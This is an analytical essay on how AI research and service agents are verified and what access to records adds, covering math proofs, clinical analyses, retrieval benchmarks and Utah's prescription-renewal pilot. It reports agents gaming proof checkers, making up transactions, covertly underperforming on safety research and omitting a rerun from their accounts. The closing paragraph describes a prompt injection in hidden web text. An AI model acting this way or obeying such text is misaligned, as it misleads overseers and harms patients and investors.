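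On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 major open problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. They estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 in total, which is less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

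### An exotic sphere and a broken signature scheme

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, by constructing an exotic sphere. This is a smooth four-dimensional space that has the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but is not smoothly the same as it. The conjecture was that no such space exists, so one example is enough to refute it. The four-dimensional sphere is the counterpart of the surface of a ball, which has two dimensions. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse pairs up their points. They are smoothly the same if some such map is also smooth in both directions, which is a stricter condition. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) gives the example of $y=x^3$, a smooth map whose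 inverse is continuous but not smooth, because it has a vertical tangent at zero.

The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counts 327,902 lines of code in 1,931 files, and a text scan of them found no placeholders for missing steps and no extra axioms. People can rely on the theorem without reading those lines or knowing how many times the model failed before it produced the proof.

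Cryptography offers another kind of check. A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can confirm who signed it. HAWK, one such scheme, was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, after 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, so halving a 128-bit strength would cut the work of breaking a key from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$.

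Other cryptographers can test an attack like this by following the argument and running it on smaller keys. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Experts had missed the weakness for two years but recognised it almost immediately once someone had written it down.

More of mathematics is becoming checkable in this way. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes how mathematicians and agents translated the proof of the original, three-dimensional conjecture into Lean. They mainly followed a book of more than 500 pages and did most of the work within half a month.

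### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, while mathematicians who write $(x/y)\cdot y=x$ assume that $y$ isn't zero. If the formal version omits that condition, an agent can refute it with $x=1$ and $y=0$, and Lean will accept the proof even though it doesn't refute the claim mathematicians meant. Developers who reward an agent for passing the checker should expect it to find gaps like this, much as Penrose's bookkeeping models found ways to make the balances agree.

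Reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. Go Check Yourself found that the exotic sphere theorem negates a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained library. The audit lists the definitions deeper in the proof as unreviewed, but they can't change what the theorem means because its statement uses only Mathlib's notions of a manifold, a sphere and a smooth map.

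The Lean proof also doesn't cover everything in OpenAI's six papers. It leaves out their argument that there are infinitely many exotic spheres and their second route to the main result. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the method behind the second route, was delighted by it but pointed out that it had no Lean proof, "so maybe it is nonsense!" In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) invites readers to have their own AIs write one.

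Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release, about 156 of the 372 problems, came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, they report, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mathematicians therefore had to compare about 156 statements with the originals and read whole manuscripts for the other 216 problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in OpenAI's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company revised 14 manuscripts and, the day after the release, withdrew three others. It withdrew them because a sign error, which is exactly the kind of mistake that Lean catches, had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

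### Hypotheses in bulk

Most of science has only noisy checks, which sometimes pass false results and fail true ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses, each that a different gene affects a disease, and 10 of them are true. A laboratory tests them all with 80% power, meaning that the test detects 80% of the true hypotheses, and the test wrongly supports 5% of the false ones. It detects 8 true hypotheses and supports $0.05\times990$, or about 50, false ones, so only 8 of about 58 positive results are true.

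In general, if a share $\pi$ of the hypotheses is true, the test has power $w$ and its false positive rate is $\alpha$, the share of positives that are true is

$$\frac{\pi w}{\pi w+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

The table shows what different improvements would do for the 1,000 hypotheses.

| Change | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
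| The test detects every true hypothesis | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| The agent proposes better hypotheses, 10% of them true | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| The laboratory retests each positive on new data | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| The laboratory accepts only 0.1% false positives, with the same amount of data | 3.1 | 1 | 76% |

A more sensitive test barely helps. The stricter threshold removes nearly all the false positives but also loses five of the eight true positives, and recovering them would take about 2.2 times as much data. Retesting is the most efficient option because the laboratory only has to repeat 58 tests.

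If an agent proposes 100,000 hypotheses of the same quality, these percentages stay the same, but the laboratory is left with 4,950 false leads instead of 50. The quality may also fall, since an agent that has used up its best ideas can keep producing worse ones at almost no cost. If only one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, fewer than 2% of the positive results will be true.

An agent can also try many analyses of each hypothesis. If it runs five independent analyses and reports any that succeed, the chance of supporting a false hypothesis rises from 5% to 23%, which gives about 224 false positives in the original 1,000. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real increase is smaller. Still, a reader who sees only the successes can't tell how many analyses failed. A laboratory should therefore make the harness log every test the agent runs, which is easier than getting a person to keep the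 same record.

Researchers at US national laboratories, universities and companies conclude in the roadmap *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) that verifying candidate discoveries is now harder than producing them. One of their examples is a well-known project in which an automated laboratory made new materials. According to a correction published later, the compounds were new to the software that predicted them, but not necessarily to science. The correction also removed one compound that had leaked from the training data.

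### How accurate research agents are

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, then writes a report that links each statement to code or a paper. Independent scientists examined 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate.

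| Type of statement | Judged accurate | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | Rerun and read the linked code |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% | Read the cited paper |
| Synthesis, or what the results mean together | 57.9% | No quick way |

Accuracy is lowest for the statements that are hardest to check, which are also the ones scientists most want from a report. The 57.9% accuracy for synthesis is based on only 19 statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Errors in the easier statements also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on three data results and one synthesis, and their errors are independent, it will be right 36% of the time.

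The agent in Kosmos ran on models from 2025. Yesil Science's *AI agents fail at independent clinical data analysis* (2026) summarises a more recent study, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2026, that tested how well Anthropic's Claude analyses clinical data. The researchers gave the agent records of 7,802 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. Over 27 runs, the agent had to propose research questions, plan the statistics and write the code.

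All nine statistical plans chose the right framework. In the 17 completed runs, the agent's survival curves, which show how many patients remain free of some event over time, nearly matched human-validated values. But only eight of the 17 written summaries were fully satisfactory, and two runs (12%) had major errors that mattered clinically. With so few runs, the true rate of such errors could be anywhere from 1.5% to 36%. The agent also did not mention in its account that it had rerun an analysis after a crash.

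The agent made the same coding errors in separate runs, and nothing in the code indicated a problem. A majority vote among runs would therefore have kept those errors. In the screening calculation, retesting removes 95% of the false positives because chance alone produced them. It removes none caused by a coding error if the same agent repeats that error in the second analysis. For a real second test, a laboratory needs new data and code from a different source.

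Benchmarks on reproducing published work divide in a similar way. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives a study's code and data and has to obtain the published results. The right answers are known numbers, and Claude Opus 4.5 had solved this benchmark by December 2025. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests judgment. An agent reads a social science paper, examines its data and code, and rates on a four-point scale how well the findings can be reproduced. The best of three existing agents chose the right rating 21.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Those agents are old by now, and a better score today wouldn't be surprising. A journal that hoped to screen submissions with an agent would need it to judge reproducibility far more than to obtain known results.

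### Open-ended research

Developers have sometimes tested research agents by submitting the agents' papers to conferences. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that peer review is a very noisy check. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

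Kirgis and colleagues tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were still unpublished, so it couldn't look up the answers. For each submission, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions then graded the papers the agent wrote, acting as conference reviewers.

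The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed research directions similar to the human researchers', then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems over dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

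The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that agents had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model or harness. Stronger models have come out since.

Agents that choose their own research questions seem to choose safe ones, and an agent can get nearly everything right by asking a question whose answer is almost obvious. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, review five papers by such agents. They gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The judgment of AI reviewers is in question, but these scores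 fit the human verdicts.

### Are the two kinds of performance diverging?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) claim that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to confirm, and its performance on open-ended tasks.

Models are clearly better at scientific work when the results can be checked quickly. They disproved famous conjectures in the same year that experts flatly rejected their research papers. This is probably because quick checks give developers a good training signal, which is the reason Reid and colleagues gave for agents' strength in software.

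A task can be easy to check and still be too hard for agents most of the time, as OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks that researchers had delegated to them in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models for users. An engineer can check inference code fairly easily by running it, comparing the outputs and timing it, while monitoring a training run takes more judgment about what looks wrong.

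How useful a success rate is depends on whether the results can be checked. If a team has good tests and the attempts are independent, it can give an agent the same inference task until a version passes, which takes about four attempts on average. A team that can't check its agent's reports on training runs gets one wrong report in five and can't tell which one. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

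It is much less clear whether the gap is growing, because showing this requires measuring each kind of task at least twice, at different times. For open-ended research, Kapoor and colleagues cite the shadow evaluations, which all three of them co-authored and which so far cover only one point in time. Other measurements, including METR's ratings and the Remote Labor Index, show agents improving fast at open-ended work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

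The Rundown AI reports that success at OpenAI on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. The two gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the odds of success (successes divided by failures) improved more on the longer tasks, by a factor of 3.6 against 2.9. Long tasks aren't necessarily open-ended, and part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The researchers still complained about "AI slop" and poor judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

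The view of Kapoor and colleagues looks stronger if one compares the most impressive results of each kind. Test scores cannot rise above 100%, but there is always a harder theorem to prove, and agents have moved from school competitions to major open problems in about a year and a half. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in July that no system in experimental science had yet made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment from start to finish, and that people had chosen the problems and run the physical experiments. On balance, the gap is real and large, but nobody has shown that it is widening. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models, and if the scores rise from 1 and 2 to 4 or 5 within a year or so, they will have good reason to stop calling the gap "growing".

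### Who an undetected error harms

When an agent produces a false finding that nobody detects, the person who runs the agent often loses least, because the finding still counts as a publication. The harm falls on people who had no part in the analysis.

False positives harm other researchers first, by wasting their time. If a laboratory needs three months to follow up each of the 58 positive results, it will spend two years on the eight true ones and about 12 years on the false ones. This delays work on the true results, and so delays help for patients who could have benefited from them. If a false lead gets as far as a clinical trial, volunteers accept the side effects of a drug that cannot help them.

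Patients can also be harmed without anyone running another experiment. Yesil Science warns that undetected errors in an analysis like the one at Moorfields could lead to wrong treatment guidelines. Doctors treat that disease with repeated injections into the eye. Suppose an agent puts some patients in the wrong group, which makes longer gaps between injections look harmless. Clinics that adopt the longer gaps will save money and please their patients, but some of those patients will slowly lose sight they could have kept. Their doctors will probably blame the disease, because it causes the same loss of sight even in patients who get the right treatment.

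## What access to the right records and documents adds

Access to more records would have prevented some of the errors described so far, but not all of them. AMIE dismissed one of two correct heart measurements because it had no access to the dates of the tests. Penrose's bookkeeping models could already read the bank's records, and they still made up transactions to match them.

### Four kinds of information

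General reference material, such as a guideline or a tax rule, is the same for every case. The case record covers one patient, company or experiment. The live state of the world is whatever is true when the agent acts, which may differ from what somebody wrote down yesterday. A fourth kind of information is available only to a person who is present.

| | Renewing lisinopril | Valuing a company | Testing a hypothesis |
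|---|---|---|---|
| General reference | Which drugs raise potassium | Accounting rules | Published papers |
| Record of the case | Kidney tests, diagnoses, past prescriptions | Filings, contracts | The dataset and notes on its collection |
| Live state | Whether a hospital stopped the drug this morning | Today's share price | The latest instrument reading |
| Presence | Swollen ankles, confusion | An idle factory | A cloudy sample |

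One kind of information cannot replace another. An agent with every guideline on potassium still doesn't know a particular patient's potassium level. Access to the patient's record should add more than access to general reference material, because language models have read a great deal of such material in training but have normally never seen the record. Information that comes only from being with the patient can't be retrieved, though a person or a device can sometimes turn it into a record. For example, a home blood pressure cuff produces a number that an agent can read.

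### How retrieval works and where it fails

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe the standard method. Software first splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector $q$ as well and compares it with each passage's vector $d$:

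$$\text{similarity}=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The software then adds the highest-scoring passages to the model's input, and the model writes its answer. An agent can also read the results, rephrase its query and search again, or search for exact words.

Suppose the patient on lisinopril had a blood test in hospital last week that showed dangerously high potassium. Retrieval can fail to stop the renewal in four ways:

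1. The result is absent or locked away, because the hospital's system doesn't share it.
2. The agent doesn't find it, because the laboratory wrote "K+" and the agent searched for "potassium".
3. The agent finds an outdated result, such as a normal one from last year.
4. The agent finds the right result and misuses it, for example by renewing the drug anyway.

Let $a$ be the chance that the fact is available, $f$ the chance that the agent finds it if it is available, $c$ the chance that what it finds is current, and $u$ the chance that it then uses the fact correctly. The chance of getting through all four stages is

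$$P=a\,f\,c\,u$$

The table compares two invented agents.

| | $a$ | $f$ | $c$ | $u$ | $P$ | $P$ with perfect access | $P$ with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with poor search | 90% | 50% | 95% | 95% | 41% | 95% | 43% |
| Agent with poor reasoning | 98% | 95% | 98% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 91% |

The agents perform about equally well but need different improvements. A hospital that bought better access to records for the agent with poor reasoning would raise that agent's performance by four percentage points.

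The more documents a task needs, the more likely the agent is to miss at least one. If a task needs 19 documents and the agent has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all 19 only 38% of the time. At 99% per document, it finds them all 83% of the time.

### A bank with 698 documents

Researchers can test how well an agent uses documents, separately from how well it finds them, by giving it exactly the documents it needs. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) did this in an extension of τ-bench that replaces the simulated airline with an invented bank. The bank has 698 documents on its products, rules and internal procedures. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. Each of the 97 tasks requires 18.6 documents on average,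 and the agent can use 51 of its tools only after it finds the documents that name them.

| What the agent received | Average success over six model set-ups |
|---|---|
| No documents | about 2% |
| Search by similarity of meaning (two versions) | 16.9% and 17.1% |
| Search by keyword | 17.0% |
| A command line for exploring the files | 19.2% |
| Exactly the documents the task required | 32.2% |

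Without the documents, agents succeed on only 2% of tasks, and only because two of the 97 tasks test whether an agent makes things up when information is missing. With perfect retrieval, the agents still failed two tasks out of three. In the formula, $u$ is about 32%, and command-line search achieves about 60% of what perfect retrieval does. This split is rough and probably overstates the contribution of retrieval, because an agent given only a few documents, all of them the right ones, can also infer that everything else is irrelevant.

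The highest success rate was 25.5% with search, by GPT-5.2, and 39.7% with the right documents supplied, by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.8% of the tasks on all four attempts. That figure would have been 2.5% if its failures had been spread randomly over the tasks. It therefore mostly failed on the same tasks each time, and running it again would not have helped much.

The model affects the search as well as the reasoning. With the same search engine, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57% of the required documents, compared with 28% for GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off. GPT-5.2 with full reasoning made up for weak searches by running more of them, 18.5 per task against 8.7 for Claude. With the command line, it did about as well as Claude but took roughly nine times as long, which would have kept a real customer waiting.

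The best models succeeded only about 12% of the time when all 698 documents, including every one they needed, were pasted into their instructions. GPT-5.2 did about twice as well when it had to search for the documents instead. A hospital that loads a patient's entire record into an agent could see the same effect.

Shi and colleagues also found that about 23% of the failures involved inefficient searches or unwarranted assumptions, such as taking a question about referral bonuses to be about credit cards. In about 14.5%, the agent mishandled products whose terms depended on each other. In about 4%, the agent accepted the customer's claims without checking them. For example, one simulated customer claimed that the bank had approved all of their disputes. The system showed that a dispute was still under review, but many agents paid out the credits anyway. An agent that renews prescriptions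 could make the same mistake when a patient says that their last blood test was fine.

The documents and customers are artificial, and the models date from late 2025. Newer models would presumably score higher, and the balance between search and reasoning may have shifted.

### Medical questions with and without retrieval

Eighteen medical experts working with Kim and colleagues checked each stage of retrieval on 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered with and without 16 passages from research literature, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia.

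Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and together they covered just 33% of the statements that a correct answer had to contain. GPT-4o used 49% of the relevant passages and Llama used 28%, and more than half of the passages that each model cited were irrelevant. The answers were slightly worse than those produced without retrieval, with drops of up to 6% in factual accuracy and about 5% in completeness. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query fixed much of this. On two harder sets of exam questions, doing both improved Llama's results by 12% and 8.2%, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%.

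Retrieval did much better with a single document. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions about the 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer. The models answered each question with and without the five best-matching passages. The retrieval step had a recall of 92%. With the passages, the share of answers containing fabricated or contradictory content fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the three weaker models.

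This design favours retrieval because the researchers took the correct answers from the same guideline they gave the models. It shows what access adds when one trusted document contains the answer, but a patient with heart failure and kidney disease may need two guidelines that recommend different things.

The same search engine can help a weak model and harm a strong one. In an invented example, the search engine returns useful passages for 40% of questions. The strong model gets 90% right on its own, 97% with useful passages and 84% with useless ones, which distract it. Retrieval therefore lowers its average slightly, from 90% to 89%. The weak model gets 50% right on its own, 85% with useful passages and 48% with useless ones, so its average rises to 63%.

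Retrieval can also improve results in testing but worsen them in use, so a company that tests only on scripted cases might adopt a harmful change. Basu and colleagues tested whether software could spot hazards in Medicaid patients' text messages, and also tried giving each model eight similar messages that doctors had already labelled. On 41 cases scripted by doctors, this raised the share of hazards caught from 82% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 100% for GPT-5.5. On the real messages, which contained 165 hazards, the number caught fell from 49 to 36 for Claude and from 53 to 43 for GPT-5.5.

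Basu and colleagues suggest that the search found poor matches for colloquial messages. The models also raised fewer false alarms (151 instead of 237 for Claude), so the examples seem to have made them less likely to raise any alarm, without making them much worse at telling hazards from harmless messages. This is still a worse result when a missed hazard does far more harm than a false alarm. The models received example messages but no guidelines, so the result is weak evidence about retrieving medical knowledge.

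### Checking a diagnosis against a guideline

Guidelines may be more useful for checking an answer than for producing one. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, tested this on an agent that works through hospital cases step by step, from the patient's history to examinations, blood tests and scans. Once the agent has settled on a diagnosis, the software retrieves the guideline for that diagnosis. It then asks a second model, the judge, whether each step agrees with the guideline. The judge's probability of answering yes, as opposed to no, is the rating $s_i$ for step $i$. The simplest version adds the ratings up on a logarithmic scale and converts the sum into a probability that the diagnosis is correct:

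$$S=\sum_i \ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i},\qquad \hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wS+b)}}$$

A rating above 0.5 increases $S$, a rating below 0.5 decreases it, and a rating of exactly 0.5 leaves it unchanged. The researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on cases with known diagnoses. In one of their examples, the agent diagnoses diverticulitis, an inflammation in the bowel wall. The patient's history fits, but the findings on tenderness and fever don't, so the probability drops to 50%. Blood tests and a scan then raise it. The full method consults several guidelines and gives less weight to early steps. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, the method looks up more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with alternatives.

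The judge's ratings significantly separated correct diagnoses from wrong ones only when it had guidelines. The full method scored over 0.94 for discrimination, where guessing scores 0.5. When the agent attempted each case several times and the software kept the highest-rated diagnosis, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. A judge with the right guideline can therefore flag likely errors, which agents' own confidence often fails to do.

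Checking a proposed diagnosis probably works better partly because its guideline is easy to find, while a list of symptoms matches thousands of passages. However, the test covered only three diseases, all with clear guidelines, and the method needs cases with known answers for calibration. It may do worse on an elderly patient with four diseases, none of which presents typically.

### What Utah's renewal agent cannot see

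Doctronic's agent works from the patient's answers and from Surescripts, which shows what doctors have prescribed and pharmacies have dispensed. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists what a full health record may add. It includes laboratory results, blood pressure over time, reactions to drugs, and diagnoses that a patient may not volunteer. Hospital discharge summaries may show that a doctor stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active. For the patient on lisinopril, the difference would be roughly this:

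| Question | Dispensing record | Full health record |
|---|---|---|
| Has a pharmacy dispensed spironolactone? | Usually answers it | Only if a doctor noted it |
| Did a hospital tell the patient to stop lisinopril? | No answer | Yes, if the summary arrived |
| How well do the kidneys work? | No answer | As of the last test |
| Has blood pressure fallen too low? | No answer | As of the last visit |
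| Is the patient pregnant, which makes lisinopril dangerous? | No answer | Sometimes |

The Utah Medical Licensing Board wants a check for contraindications, or reasons not to give a drug, at every prescription renewal. A dispensing record can be used to check for drug interactions, but many contraindications, such as failing kidneys, appear only in the health record or in what the patient says.

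Missing records weaken another safeguard. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) assured the board that the agent must escalate any case with conflicting information. But if a patient denies having kidney disease and the agent can't see the record that contradicts them, it won't detect the conflict and so won't escalate the case under this rule.

Health records also have gaps. About 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified record systems in 2021, but these systems often fail to exchange information. Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in Utah may add to the gaps. The company reports renewals to Surescripts but doesn't alert the patient's own doctor, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

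### Must an agent know more than a pharmacist?

The main argument against requiring the record is that people renew prescriptions without it. The office's version has roughly these steps:

1. In most states, pharmacists may give an emergency refill on the basis of dispensing history alone. In Utah, the refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.
2. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see.
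3. Emergency doctors often rely on Surescripts or the patient's word, and doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of renewals with little review of recent tests.
4. A rule that the agent must have the full record would therefore hold it to a standard that several ordinary services don't meet.

The conclusion that the rule is unjustified follows only if those services are acceptable and comparable to the agent. The office itself questions whether they are comparable. An emergency doctor examines the patient and measures vital signs, and a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them. A text conversation doesn't directly provide any of this. Emergency prescriptions are also usually short, while the agent renews drugs for chronic disease, where past results matter most. The office concludes that the comparison is "not a complete defense" of the pilot.

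The comparison with pharmacists is the weakest, because an emergency refill only covers a patient until somebody reaches the prescriber, whereas the agent replaces the prescriber and may renew a prescription for up to 90 days at a time. Telehealth is a closer comparison, especially where the doctor only exchanges messages with the patient. An agent can also ask every question every time. On its page about the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy mentions anecdotal reports of more thorough medical histories, but it has no robust evidence of benefits yet.

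The existing services may also be unacceptable. The office cites research linking prescription errors, particularly for patients on many drugs, to emergency doctors relying on dispensing records and what patients tell them.

### Encouragement or a requirement

The office considered three options.

| Option | Condition for a renewal | If the patient declines |
|---|---|---|
| A: requirement | The agent retrieves the record, or the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment | No renewal |
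| B: encouragement | On the first or second visit, the agent recommends sharing the record or booking the appointment | The agent can still renew, and the company records the reason |
| C: no change | None | The question does not arise |

It recommended B, arguing that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which a record matters most, that the agent would know about as much as other services do, and that the pilot would produce valuable data, including on why patients decline. The second reason repeats the comparison that the office had just called incomplete.

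The office's first reason, that the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. The memorandum proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory values on file before each release, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. It proposes no such condition for lisinopril or spironolactone, although doctors normally monitor potassium and kidney function in patients who take them.

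The office also seems to overstate how many patients a requirement would exclude. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Under Option A, those patients could still take the free appointment, so the requirement would exclude only people who can't or won't use either route. Their number is unknown. But a first appointment with a new provider does not recover years of test results.

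Suppose, using invented numbers, that for 10 of 1,000 patients the record or appointment would reveal a danger that the agent's questions miss. Option A catches eight of these, but 50 other patients refuse both routes and go without tablets they need. Option B catches six, because more people decline, but leaves nobody without tablets. If a bad renewal does nine times as much harm as a good one does good ($H=9B$), Option A is worth $72B-50B=22B$ more than no condition, and Option B is worth $54B$ more. Option A is better only if $H$ is above $25B$.

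For a drug that seldom causes serious harm, $H$ may well be below $25B$, in which case encouragement is enough, but for a blood thinner $H$ is probably far higher. A requirement for each drug that needs recent tests therefore makes more sense than one rule for the whole list, and the conditions on blood thinners and chlorthalidone are the best part of the memorandum. Encouragement would also work less well if the patients who decline are the ones with something worrying in their records. Asking patients why they declined may not reveal this, since someone hiding a diagnosis can choose "privacy".

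The State of Utah's slides for the medical board list improved requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot, but don't name an option. The same choice will come up again in three new pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

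### Filings, licensed data and scientific papers

Much of the financial record is public but hard to search. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 150 questions about companies' filings. The model answered 19% correctly when it searched a store of many companies' filings, 50% when the store held only the right filing, and 85% when it was given the relevant pages. The main obstacle was finding the page, whereas agents in the τ-Knowledge bank mostly failed to use what they had. The *FinanceBench* questions mainly required looking up and combining reported figures, which takes less reasoning than applying several bank rules at once. Today's agents search repeatedly and would do much better than a 2023 model that searched once.

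Other financial data, such as live prices, analysts' forecasts and the terms of private deals, requires a licence. A bank may pay for a database and still have no right to feed it to an outside company's model. An agent without access may take a substitute from a free website without saying so. Suppose a company splits each share into ten, cutting the share price to about a tenth. If the agent multiplies the price from before the split by the new number of shares, it values the company at about ten times its market price, even though each number was correct for its date.

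In science, a paywall often leaves an agent with only a paper's abstract. *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles* (Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister, 1999) compared abstracts with full papers in six medical journals. Depending on the journal, between 18% and 68% of the abstracts contained data that disagreed with the paper or didn't appear in it. Many of the discrepancies were probably small, but an abstract also leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a study, such as how many patients dropped out and which analyses the researchers tried.

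Retracted papers create the opposite problem, because the agent can read them but shouldn't rely on them. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall et al., 2025) had GPT-4o mini assess 217 articles that had been retracted or had other serious problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Access to retraction records is an easy remedy, since the harness can look up every paper in Retraction Watch's free database before the model reads it. The lookup won't flag later papers that relied on a retracted one, or bad papers that nobody has retracted.

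### What access costs

A patient who wants blood pressure tablets may not want to share a health record that mentions an abortion or a psychiatric diagnosis. The Utah office lists privacy among the reasons a patient might give for declining. Each service that holds a copy of the record could also leak it. The harness could reduce these risks by fetching only what is relevant to the decision, such as the latest kidney tests, current drugs and any pregnancy. This may also make the agent more accurate, since models did badly when given all 698 of the bank's documents at once. But the agent will miss any warning in a part of the record that nobody thought to include.

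Access also exposes an agent to errors in the documents. The research agent Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers in an average run. If one paper in 1,000 is seriously misleading, an average run has a 78% chance of including at least one. In medicine, staff may copy an old drug list from one visit's notes to the next, so a drug the patient stopped taking two years ago still looks current.

Some misleading content is deliberate. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document for the model to follow. For example, a company could put white text on a white page of its website telling any AI system to rate its shares a buy. A human analyst would not see the text, but an agent that reads the page's code would. The attack can do more harm if the agent can place trades than if it only advises, so a firm that gives an agent more sources should also consider which actions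 to allow it.

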